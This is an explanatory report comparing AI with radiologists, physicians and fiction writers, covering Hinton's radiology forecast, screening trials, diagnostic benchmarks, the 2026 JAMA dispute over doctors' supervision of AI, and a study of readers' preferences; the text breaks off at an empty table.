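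The gain in sensitivity is statistically firmer but harder to interpret. The published rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, and that about 82 interval cancers followed with AI and 93 without. The extra cancers found therefore far outnumber the interval cancers avoided. Some of the extra cancers might have appeared after the two years, and some might never have caused harm. But the gain was in invasive cancers, not in those still confined to where they began, which makes it less likely that most of the extra detections were harmless.

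MASAI compared one radiologist using AI against two radiologists, so it does not show that the AI itself reads mammograms better than a radiologist. A radiologist still looked at every scan. In American clinics, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so there is usually no second reading for AI to replace.

### Where AI does better and where it still does worse

AI did better than radiologists on some narrow tasks well before Hinton's first deadline. CheXNet, a 2017 model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of certified radiologists, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. AI can also find things in images that radiologists can't see. *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (Topol, 2026) reports that models can detect type 2 diabetes from a chest X-ray and heart disease risk from a mammogram. Topol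 calls this superhuman vision, but says much of it needs further validation before doctors can use it.

General-purpose models have done worse on difficult images. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested people and models on 50 hard cases, each with a single clear diagnosis that they had to name from the image alone. Four certified radiologists averaged 83%, four trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Singh, 2025) reports that the newer model reached 51% two months later, passing the trainees.

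By the benchmark's second edition in 2026, which included 200 cases and 16 models, the best model was almost as accurate as the radiologists but still trailed them on the main score, which counts confidence as well as accuracy. Readers gain points for a confident correct answer, lose as many for a confident wrong one, and get zero for "I don't know". The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

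The scoring deducts points for confident errors but not for admitting ignorance. The maximum works out at 10 points a case. A reader who is right on 120 cases and confidently wrong on the other 80 would score 1,200 − 800 = 400. One who is right on the same 120 and admits not knowing the rest would score 1,200. The second reader would be far more useful in a hospital, because a colleague could look at the 80 open cases, whereas nobody would know which of the first reader's answers to check.

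The benchmark uses deliberately hard cases, so its results are weak evidence about performance on routine scans. It also omits the patient's history and earlier images, which radiologists normally use. The best models' raw accuracy rose so quickly between the two editions that the remaining gap may not last long.

### More radiologists, better paid

The number of radiologists in the United States rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to Neiman Institute figures quoted in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Works in Progress reports that vacancy rates were at a record high in 2025 and that radiologists' average income was $520,000, the second highest of any medical specialty. Their income was 48% higher than in 2015, but consumer prices rose by roughly a third over the same period, so the real increase was closer to a tenth.

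Training has expanded too. American programmes offered 1,241 diagnostic radiology posts in 2026, 31 more than the year before, and filled 97.6% of them, down from 98.4%. These figures come from *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026), a blog post by the radiology vendor Synthesis Health, which also describes a severe shortage.

The shortage has little to do with AI. *As the Radiologist Shortage Continues, The Specialty Copes and Hopes for Change*, from RSNA, the main North American radiology society, attributes it to early retirements, stagnant funding for training posts and growing numbers of scans. Issue Number One (2026) adds an ageing population and rising cancer rates, and reports that AI does not yet save enough work to relieve the pressure.

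### Why AI has not replaced them

The most popular explanation is that radiologists do much more than read images. Works in Progress cites a 2012 study of three hospitals, where staff radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images. They spent the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors, teaching and doing other work. One of the magazine's readers objected that the total time included meals and procedures that many radiologists never perform. A commenter at Understanding AI said that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read images.

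If reading images does make up 36% of radiologists' work, and AI had taken over all of it with nothing else changing, hospitals would have needed about a third fewer radiologists. Their other work explains why the profession would survive such a change, but not why it grew.

A better explanation is that AI did not take over reading scans, partly because many models do worse outside the places where developers tested them. Works in Progress reports that accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals, which may use different equipment or record data differently. In 2024, 38% of the models with a reported number of test sites had been tested at only one hospital. One radiologist described a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Wachter recounts a demonstration in which a system found a fracture in one forearm bone but missed one an inch away in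 the other, because its developers had trained it only on the first bone.

The earlier mammography software did badly in ordinary use after encouraging trials. American radiologists were using it on about 74% of mammograms by 2010, but a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the clinics that adopted it did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. MASAI is important partly because it tested a newer system inside a national screening programme and got a much better result. Some newer models also perform well on outside data. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) reports an international study in which a model for prostate scans reached an AUC of 89% on such data, meaning that, given one patient with cancer and one without, the model would rate the one with cancer as the higher risk 89% of the time.

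Regulation and insurance also keep a doctor involved. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, has much stricter requirements for software that works alone than for software that assists a doctor. Developers usually need a separate approval for each diagnosis, which Wachter says may cost more than $1 million. Malpractice insurers often cover only readings that a physician has reviewed, because one faulty program could harm many patients. One company solved the insurance problem for its autonomous eye-screening system by agreeing to cover clinics for the software's errors, but it also limits the system to clear photographs of adults who haven't already been diagnosed with the disease it screens for.

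Some hospital managers think the rules are now the main obstacle. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said they could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk -- it moves it to patients* disputes this. But the rules can't be the only obstacle, because radiologists make limited use even of the tools they are allowed to have. By early 2026 the FDA had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices, three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. Yet a 2024 estimate put the share of radiologists using any AI at 48%. In a 2025 survey of people who had begun testing or using AI in radiology, only 19% reported a high degree of success.

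Hinton's preferred explanation in 2026 was that cheaper reading leads doctors to order more scans. This happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists became 27% more productive at reading ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive at CT scans within a year. In the United States, scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and Works in Progress reports no layoffs. AI could have the same effect if it made reading much faster, but so far it mostly has not. Hinton's explanation is therefore a weak account of the growth since 2016, though it is a good reason to doubt that faster AI will cut jobs.

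### How radiologists use an AI's predictions

Combining radiologists with AI might help if neither is reliable enough alone. Langlotz gave Knowable Magazine the hypothetical example of an AI that detects 95% of lung nodules, compared with 90% for radiologists. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss only 0.5% of nodules. To achieve that rate, the radiologist would have to accept the AI's answer whenever it was right and reject it whenever it was wrong.

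For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not consistently help.

The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgment, and they treated the two as independent evidence even though both were based on the same image. The researchers found that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it was usually better to give a case to the AI alone or a radiologist alone than to a radiologist with AI help.

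Radiologists can also trust software too much. In a 2004 trial with older software, breast screening specialists who saw the computer's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a separate group reading the same films without prompts found 68%. The gap was largest where the software had missed the cancer, which suggests that many specialists took the absence of a prompt as reassurance. The two studies point to different errors, but both are evidence against assuming that a doctor's review will always improve an AI's decisions. Doctors were still disputing this in 2026.

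### Ability, timing or employment

The argument that Hinton was right about AI's ability relies on narrow tasks. A year after his prediction, AI could detect pneumonia better than a panel of radiologists, and it can now find signs of disease that no radiologist can see. But Hinton said deep learning would do better than radiologists, who look for everything that might be wrong in an image. By that standard, his prediction had failed by 2021, and in the 2026 edition of RadLE the best models still trailed radiologists when scoring took confidence into account.

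Hinton thinks only his timing was wrong. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he admits he underestimated the time needed by about a factor of three, which would move the original five-year deadline to about 2031. The rapid improvement of general models makes that date more plausible than it looked in 2024. Wachter also thinks Hinton may be right about the direction, but expects any job losses to take several decades because better models won't by themselves remove the legal and practical obstacles.

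The employment forecast implied by Hinton's advice failed most clearly. AI Forecast Ledger marks the whole prediction as missed for that reason, although the number of radiologists is a poor measure of how well AI reads scans. Following the advice would have done harm even if Hinton was only 10 or 15 years early. Radiologists in the United States train for about five years after medical school, so stopping intake in 2016 would have cut the supply of new ones from 2021. Losing five year groups at roughly today's intake would have removed about 6,000 people, equal to a sixth of the 2023 workforce, during a shortage.

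Gans argues that because radiology looked unusually easy to automate, the profession's growth should make people more confident that AI won't displace workers elsewhere. But for most of the decade AI could not read every kind of scan, so the growth in jobs is mainly evidence of what happens when AI can do only part of the work. Radiologists also have protections that many other workers lack, including licensing rules and insurers that require a doctor's signature. Hinton expects call centre workers to fare much worse, because cheaper calls would not lead customers to make many more of them.

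## Medical diagnosis and the 2026 dispute over doctors' supervision of AI

In August 2026 the American medical journal JAMA published an essay predicting that AI working alone will soon give better medical care than either doctors alone or doctors and AI working together. The essay is about language models that question patients, diagnose them and recommend treatment, whereas Hinton's prediction was about reading images. Its four authors are Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania and former White House adviser on health policy; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the same university; Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist; and Khosla's son Neal, who runs an online primary care company.

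The essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* argues against relying on hybrid care, in which a physician and an AI system decide together or the physician reviews the AI's decisions. American medical organizations favour hybrid care. The American Medical Association (AMA) calls AI "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI assists doctors, and the American College of Physicians would limit it to "a supportive role". Robert Wachter expects doctors aided by AI to provide the best care, and AI alone to provide medicine's "economy class".

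### The argument and the authors' interests

Emanuel and his co-authors claim that language models already match or outperform licensed physicians at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing the treatment that guidelines recommend, and managing chronic diseases. They expect the gap to widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it may lose skills. They also argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, a doctor who steps in to correct it makes care worse. They conclude that autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. The prediction does not cover surgery, childbirth or other physical procedures.

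The claim about the five tasks holds even if a model only matches doctors, but the claim about supervision applies only to a model that is consistently better. If AI only matches doctors at a task, or its lead disappears in a real clinic, the essay gives no reason to remove the doctor from that task.

Three of the essay's four authors have financial ties to companies that could gain from autonomous AI. Vinod Khosla invested early in OpenAI and has also invested in Curai Health, the company Neal Khosla runs. According to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Neal Khosla wrote that Curai's mission was to prove that AI could outperform humans at medicine's core cognitive work. Emanuel is a venture partner at a firm that invests in healthcare, according to *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile opinion piece in The Medical Republic. The piece also complains that JAMA's press release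 called the essay a "peer-reviewed study" when it was an opinion column.

The oncologist Vinay Prasad replied that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. He would welcome a rebuttal by someone without such ties, if JAMA also published such rebuttals to articles about drugs and devices. The authors' interests are a good reason to check the studies they cite. Google and Microsoft, which also have a stake in the results, ran some of those studies on their own systems.

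### Doctors and models on the same cases

Most of the evidence on the five tasks comes from vignettes, written case summaries that researchers use to test diagnosis without a live patient. In 2024 Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors six vignettes and scored their diagnostic reasoning. Doctors with their usual reference tools scored 74%, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. Nobody had published the cases, so the model is unlikely to have memorized them.

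Six cases are too few to measure a gap precisely. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested a newer OpenAI model, o1-preview, on the same vignettes. It scored 97%, and its estimated lead over doctors without AI was 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from just below zero to 41. On five other vignettes, about treatment rather than diagnosis, the model's lead was 48 points and statistically significant.

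The same researchers also used the records of 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department, as the staff had written them. OpenAI's o1 and two senior physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three stages, with more information at each. Two other physicians rated the lists without being told who had produced them, and usually said they couldn't tell. The figures are the share of lists that included the exact diagnosis or something very close.

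| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival and triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about 51 patients and the better of the two doctors about 42. By admission, the gap had shrunk to two patients. This is the best of the diagnostic comparisons on paper cases because nobody had tidied the records for the test, but two doctors are a small sample of experts. Brodeur and colleagues also point out that emergency staff mostly have to decide who needs treatment first, whom to admit and what to do immediately. A more accurate list of diagnoses may not change any of those decisions.

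Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) questions the patient in a text chat. Tu and colleagues (2025), Saab and colleagues (2026) and Liévin and colleagues (2026) each compared a version of AMIE with about 20 primary care doctors, using actors as patients. Ferber and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent in a simulated emergency department, where it had to request examinations and tests itself. They compared it with ten doctors on 311 cases. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, in *Nature Medicine*, collects these results.

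| Study | Model | Measure | Doctors | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh (2024) | GPT-4 | Score for diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 92% |
| Tu (2025) | AMIE, on PaLM 2 | Correct diagnosis listed first | 66% | 78% |
| Saab (2026) | AMIE, on Gemini 2.0 Flash | Correct diagnosis among the first three | 68% | 80% |
| Liévin (2026) | AMIE, on Gemini 1.5 Flash | Appropriate plan at the first visit | 72% | 95% |
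| Ferber (2026) | GPT-4o and o1-preview | Correct diagnosis | 78% | 88% |

Microsoft reported the most lopsided result. Its Diagnostic Orchestrator, which had OpenAI's o3 play a panel of doctors, worked through 56 difficult cases on a budget of $8,000 for tests. It reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did and cost 19% less per case, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). But the physicians worked without the colleagues, textbooks and internet access they would normally have. Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Microsoft announced a tool that was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

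Most of these models are now several generations old. PaLM 2 and GPT-4 date from 2023, and OpenAI had already replaced o1 when the emergency study appeared. Current models would probably score higher on the same tests, so the results may understate what AI can do. However, the design of the tests tends to make the results overstate it.

### How written cases and text chat can favour AI

Whoever writes a vignette has already done much of a doctor's work by selecting the relevant facts. If a vignette mentions a patient's recent trip abroad, the trip probably matters, whereas a real patient may not think to mention it, or may mention it among a dozen irrelevant details. Ferber's simulation made the agent ask for information, but it generated the patient's answers from discharge summaries. Doctors write those once they know the diagnosis, so the summaries may emphasize the symptoms that point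 to it.

Text chat handicaps doctors in a different way, because they normally talk to patients, watch them and examine them, and few had practised diagnosing strangers by typing. Physicians who judged the conversations in Tu's study rated 97% of AMIE's efforts to draw out the patient's complaints favourably, against 50% of the doctors'. For questions about other symptoms, the figures were 88% and 35%. Part of this gap may be due to typing, since a doctor who types slowly will ask fewer questions. The gap would still matter in an online clinic that offers only text chat.

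AI may do well with actors and written cases but badly with ordinary people. Bean and colleagues (2026), at Oxford, had members of the public consult chatbots about medical scenarios. The chatbots did substantially worse at diagnosis with these users than when given the written case. Wachter took this as evidence that patients don't know which facts are important, so a physician has to draw those facts out.

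In a reply that appears in Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the users in Bean's study were passing on somebody else's symptoms. In their example, the case described the worst headache of the patient's life, but the user typed only that it was a bad headache. They argue that a person who had that headache would have called it the worst of their life.

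This is a reasonable criticism of Bean's study, but it also applies to the AMIE conversations that Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite instead. The actors in those conversations also presented somebody else's symptoms, and they had training that real patients don't get. The more important difference may be that AMIE's developers designed it to take a medical history by asking questions. A patient who consults an ordinary chatbot today is probably closer to the people in Bean's study, while an autonomous clinic would presumably use something more like AMIE.

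### Studies in clinics

Google and a Boston hospital tested AMIE with real patients in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). Before an urgent primary care appointment, each of 100 adults chatted with a version of AMIE that ran on Gemini 2.5. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. Eight weeks later, three physicians used medical records to settle on a final diagnosis for each of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close, first in 56% of cases, among its first three suggestions in 75%, and somewhere on its list in 90%.

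A commenter on Prasad's post described the 56% as a collapse from AMIE's success with actors. That figure was lower than the equivalent 78% in Tu's study, but the patients were different and the clinic study gave no such percentage for doctors. In 52 of the 98 cases no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE was often scored against a clinician's best judgment.

The researchers had other physicians rate the diagnoses and treatment plans without knowing whether AMIE or the patient's own clinician had produced them. The raters found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but judged the clinicians' plans more practical and better value for money. The clinicians had two advantages: they could examine the patient, and they had received AMIE's conversation and list of diagnoses beforehand. It is impressive that AMIE came close without an examination,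 but the essay's argument against supervision depends on AI clearly outperforming doctors.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler put more weight on a study by Zeltzer of 461 real online visits. An AI chatted with each patient and recommended treatment, then a physician saw the patient and could consult the AI's recommendation. Judges rated the physicians' recommendations worse overall than the AI's. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses what appears to be the same study and reports that the AI and the physician disagreed in 199 cases. In 111 of these, at least one recommendation was inadequate or potentially harmful. The physician's was worse in 71 cases and the AI's in 40.

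Those figures favour the AI, and the patients were real, though the visits were for common complaints. The physicians had access to the AI's recommendations but may not have read them, so the figures don't show that they rejected good advice. In the AMIE clinic study, clinicians said in 16 of the 60 survey responses that they had no chance to look at the AI's material before the appointment.

The largest trial tested AI as an assistant. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Kenya to work with or without AI. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. GPT-4o checked their electronic notes in the background, according to WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and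 counted how many had a treatment failure within 14 days.

Officers with AI wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans, but 2.2% of their patients had a treatment failure, compared with 2.0% of the other officers' patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore neither established nor ruled out a benefit. The researchers' best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The model cost about four cents a patient, so if the benefit is real, each failure avoided would cost about $8 in usage fees.

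An earlier study in the same network of clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), covered 39,849 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI. A reduction of that size may not visibly improve patients' health, partly because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway.

A Nigerian study suggests another reason for caution about ratings of written notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), Abaluck, Pless and colleagues had health workers at two clinics write a care plan for each patient and revise it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined the same patient and later rated both versions without knowing which was which. Academic physicians who saw only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

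Laboratory tests on the patients showed that the AI's feedback led health workers to drop some unnecessary malaria tests but add unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. The workers did not detect significantly more disease. The academic reviewers could judge whether a plan fitted the notes, but not whether the notes had left something out. Most comparisons of AI and doctors on written cases have the same weakness, because their judges never met a patient.

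In one small trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to set their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary medical care. Medical Economics lists the trial among the essay's evidence. Adjusting one drug towards a measured target is a very narrow task, so the trial provides little evidence about diagnosis, but this kind of work could become autonomous first.

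### Errors that could seriously harm a patient

Average scores can hide rare, dangerous mistakes. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. For each case, three physicians rated how much harm it would do to take or omit each plausible action, such as ordering a scan or starting an antibiotic. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

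In the revised 2026 results, the AI systems' recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, where the AI failed to recommend something important. The automated grader often counted an action as missing if the AI had implied it without stating it, so the true rates may be lower. The systems also did worse when the researchers changed details that should not have affected the advice.

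The 24.6% and the 2.9% both describe AI systems on the market, so critics and supporters could each quote a figure that suits them. Four specialized tools that look up medical sources before they answer had the lowest rates. A hospital therefore has more reason to ask which system it is buying than whether AI in general is safe. To compare that system with its doctors, it would also need the equivalent rate for them, but Southwick quotes Emanuel as conceding that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose patients.

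### Whether a doctor's supervision makes AI worse

A simple calculation makes the essay's seemingly paradoxical claim about supervision plausible. Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A doctor who reviews its work corrects half of the 100 errors (50 cases) but wrongly overrules 5% of the correct answers (45 cases), so the review helps slightly. If a better AI is right in 990 cases, the same doctor corrects 5 errors and introduces about 50. To break even, the doctor would have to wrongly overrule only about 0.5% of the correct answers.

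A doctor who knew how good the AI was might well intervene less often. Errors also differ in importance. If the 5 errors the doctor catches would have killed the patients, and the 50 the doctor introduces each lead only to a return visit, the review is worth having even though it lowers accuracy. As in the dispute over Meehl's broken-leg example, whether review is worthwhile depends on how well doctors can tell when to overrule, especially when a mistake would be serious.

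The essay relies on a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. According to Medical Economics, combining the two improved performance where people alone were better than AI, but where AI alone was better, the combination did significantly worse than the AI. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone.

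Goh's 2024 experiment fits this pattern because it also tested doctors who could use GPT-4. They scored 76%, barely above the 74% of doctors without it and far below the 92% GPT-4 scored alone. In 2025 Goh and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 92 doctors on how to treat patients, and McDuff and colleagues had 20 doctors diagnose difficult published cases with and without a version of PaLM 2. The last column divides the doctors' gain from using AI by the AI's lead over doctors working without it.

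| Study | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the AI's lead that doctors gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh (2024), diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| McDuff (2025), correct diagnosis among ten | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Goh (2025), treatment decisions | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |

In all three experiments, doctors with AI did better than doctors alone but worse than the AI alone. A hospital that must employ a doctor anyway therefore still gains from providing the AI, and the common summary that doctors "make AI worse" is true only if using AI alone is an option. The size of the loss varies a lot, and on treatment decisions, having a doctor in charge lowered performance by less than one point.

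These experiments also differed from ordinary supervision, because the doctors used a model's help to write their own answers instead of approving or rejecting a finished AI decision. The Kenyan trial was closer to supervision. Its AI raised a red alert when it classified a clinical officer's notes as containing something wrong or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and considered the AI's advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195, and the experts judged their response unjustified in 716. The Nigerian health workers also filtered advice poorly, as they were only slightly more likely than chance to pick the advice that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

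These results support Emanuel's claim that people can be bad at filtering AI advice, though neither group consisted of physicians. But in Nigeria the advice was about as likely to move prescriptions and tests away from the physician's choices as towards them, so following it without human review would not have produced good care.

Wu and colleagues gave 101 American doctors cases from the NOHARM benchmark and had them work with no AI, with the much newer GPT-5.4, or with any tool they liked. Doctors scored higher with AI than without it, but still lower than many AI systems alone. Many hardly used the AI, and those who used it exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average. They often left out good recommendations the model had given them.

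The researchers calculated what would have happened if the doctors had added all of the model's recommendations to their own plans. These combined plans would have beaten both the doctors and GPT-5.4, evidently because doctors and AI were missing different things. So the rule that doctors worsen the results of an AI that outperforms them describes how people have worked with AI so far, and better teamwork might change it. But in the calculation, the doctor adds to the AI's plan and never deletes anything from it, which is nearly the opposite of the supervision the AMA wants.

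A hospital could also divide the cases, giving some to AI alone and others to doctors, as Agarwal and colleagues suggested for chest X-rays. Emanuel and his co-authors could accept such a division for tasks where doctors remain better. According to Medical Economics, they acknowledge a few recent studies in which physicians matched or beat AI, for example at diagnosing one heart rhythm disorder and cases with unusual features.

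There is much less evidence for deskilling. The clearest example comes from endoscopists, who performed worse without AI after they had worked with AI-assisted colonoscopy. Finding abnormal growths on a screen is a visual skill, and doctors may lose it faster or slower than the ability to work out a diagnosis. Deskilling would weaken the case for having doctors supervise AI, because they would be worse at it. But it would also be a reason to keep them involved, because Emanuel accepts that hospitals will need doctors who can manage without AI when a power cut or cyberattack takes the computers down.

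### The replies about evidence

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told *Wired* that some of the studies behind the essay were simulations rather than blinded experiments (Landymore, 2026, *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper*). He also cited Bean's results. His point about simulations is correct and important, but a simulation can be blinded, and the judges in the Boston emergency study did not know whose diagnoses they were reading. Eric Topol was more precise, writing that the claim of AI superiority "remains unproven" because the studies weren't based on real-world medicine. His criticism fits most of the evidence, though it is a little too sweeping given Zeltzer's 461 visits.

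Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician in San Francisco who also worked on NOHARM, raised a deeper objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. Researchers who study healthcare quality distinguish processes, such as ordering the right test, from outcomes, such as whether the patient recovers. Hospitals have spent decades improving processes that turned out to have little effect on outcomes, and Ranji thinks AI research is repeating the mistake. His example is the Kenyan trial, in which the AI improved the notes and plans but not the rate of treatment failure.

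Ranji is right that the five tasks are all processes. The Kenyan trial is a weaker example than it looks. Its result is compatible with a worthwhile benefit, and because the AI was advising clinical officers, the trial can't show what AI alone would have done. Ranji asks for comparisons in real clinics that measure patients' health, their experience of care and unintended harm. No study of general diagnosis has yet randomly assigned patients to AI alone, a doctor alone or hybrid care and followed their health.

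Emanuel largely agrees that such studies are missing. In the interview with Southwick, he called the shortage of real-life tests "one of the big problems" and blamed it on a lack of rules about regulation, liability and payment. Regulators want evidence before they allow autonomous AI, but researchers can't easily gather it until somebody allows a trial.

Wachter concedes more than Whyte does. He agrees that AI will often beat doctors when it has a curated set of facts, and that doctors who intervene may get in the way. He also expects AI to eventually assemble the facts from a messy case by itself. But he compares doctors to hotel doormen, who seem only to open doors. When a hotel replaces them with automatic doors, it discovers that they did other things too. Whyte similarly wrote that Emanuel "may be right about the tasks" but that medicine is not a collection of tasks.

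Emanuel and Baker-Butler answered Wachter that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas doctors make the wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year. They also cited studies in which 15% to 35% of older Americans living outside institutions were prescribed drugs unsuitable for their age. This is a good answer to anyone who treats human care as the safe default. But they assume that AI would make fewer such errors in ordinary clinics, which the critics dispute. They also don't identify doctors' other contributions or explain what would be lost without them.

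Prasad does address one of those contributions. He estimates that an oncologist may spend only about 5% of the week discussing end-of-life care, and says a nurse or a palliative care doctor could do that too. If so, patients' need for human company is a reason to keep people in medicine, but not necessarily to keep physicians in their present role.

### Accountability and professional interest

Some of the AMA's case doesn't depend on how accurate AI is. *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, an article by the association, explains its opposition to licensing AI as a physician. The AMA has also called for clear accountability for clinical AI. Somebody must answer for it if an AI working alone harms a patient, and current rules on liability and payment assume a supervising clinician. Whyte's insistence that physicians "have to be in the loop" fits those rules.

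But a doctor's signature may make someone accountable without making care safer. In an interview with Health Populi, *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recounts a question from Michelle Mello, a legal scholar at Stanford: if an AI has been right 20 times in a row and then makes a mistake, is it fair to sue the doctor who had learned to trust it? If Emanuel is right about supervision, the law would be requiring a review that makes care worse so that there is someone to blame. The developer or the clinic could take on the liability instead, as the company with the autonomous eye-screening system did. The essay agrees that governments and insurers have to settle who is liable before autonomous care can spread.

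Whyte also asked whether anyone with chest pain would want "to be treated by an LLM" in an emergency room. Many people wouldn't, but their preference doesn't show which care is better. Emanuel expects the public to forgive deaths caused by doctors more readily than deaths caused by machines. A health system could reasonably consider this even if AI caused fewer deaths, because patients who don't trust a clinic may avoid it.

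Autonomous AI could reduce doctors' income, authority and status, which the AMA exists partly to defend. But its members are not hostile to the technology itself, since 81% of doctors in its March 2026 survey used AI at work, about twice the share in 2023.

The argument became more openly about status at the end of September 2026, when the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., claimed that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash* (Landi, 2026) reports the remark and an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI can already perform 16% to 22% of American outpatient care. The AMA and five specialty societies responded that describing AI as smarter than physicians diminishes their expertise, according to *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell,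 2026). That objection is about respect and would apply whether or not the claim was true. A more specific weakness in Kennedy's claim is that a model may well have more medical knowledge than any one doctor but less information about the patient, whom the doctor can examine.

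## Fiction by AI models and by trained writers

Researchers can't settle whether one passage of fiction is better than another the way they can usually settle whether a diagnosis was right. Those who test AI against human writers mostly ask readers to compare passages blind, so the result depends partly on which readers they ask.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) wanted to know whether AI trained on authors' books could compete with those authors, a question that matters in lawsuits against AI companies. The team, which included the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, gave the same passages to trained and general readers. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, and revised the paper in 2026.

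### Imitations of 50 authors

The human competitors were 28 young writers, nearly all of whom held or were studying for a master of fine arts (MFA), the standard American degree in creative writing. Each passage had to imitate one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie or Margaret Atwood, in up to 450 words. For each author, the writers received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style, and a summary of a real passage to turn back into fiction. The summary for Ottessa Moshfegh described a narrator who records the news on 11 September 2001 and keeps rewatching a woman's leap from the North Tower. The writers chose which authors to imitate, had no time limit and earned $75 a passage. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 passages in total.

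In the prompting-only condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers, and each produced one passage per author. In the other condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the books of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained the model to turn the description back into the author's words. They left out the passage used in the test. Each fine-tuned model then wrote one passage, which was compared with all three human versions.

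The 28 writers were also the trained readers, though nobody judged their own work. The general readers were 516 people with college degrees, recruited online. Three trained readers and about 20 general readers judged each pair. To judge quality, they chose the better-written passage. To judge style, they also saw the original and chose the passage closer to it. The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI, with the study's odds ratio in brackets.

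| | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
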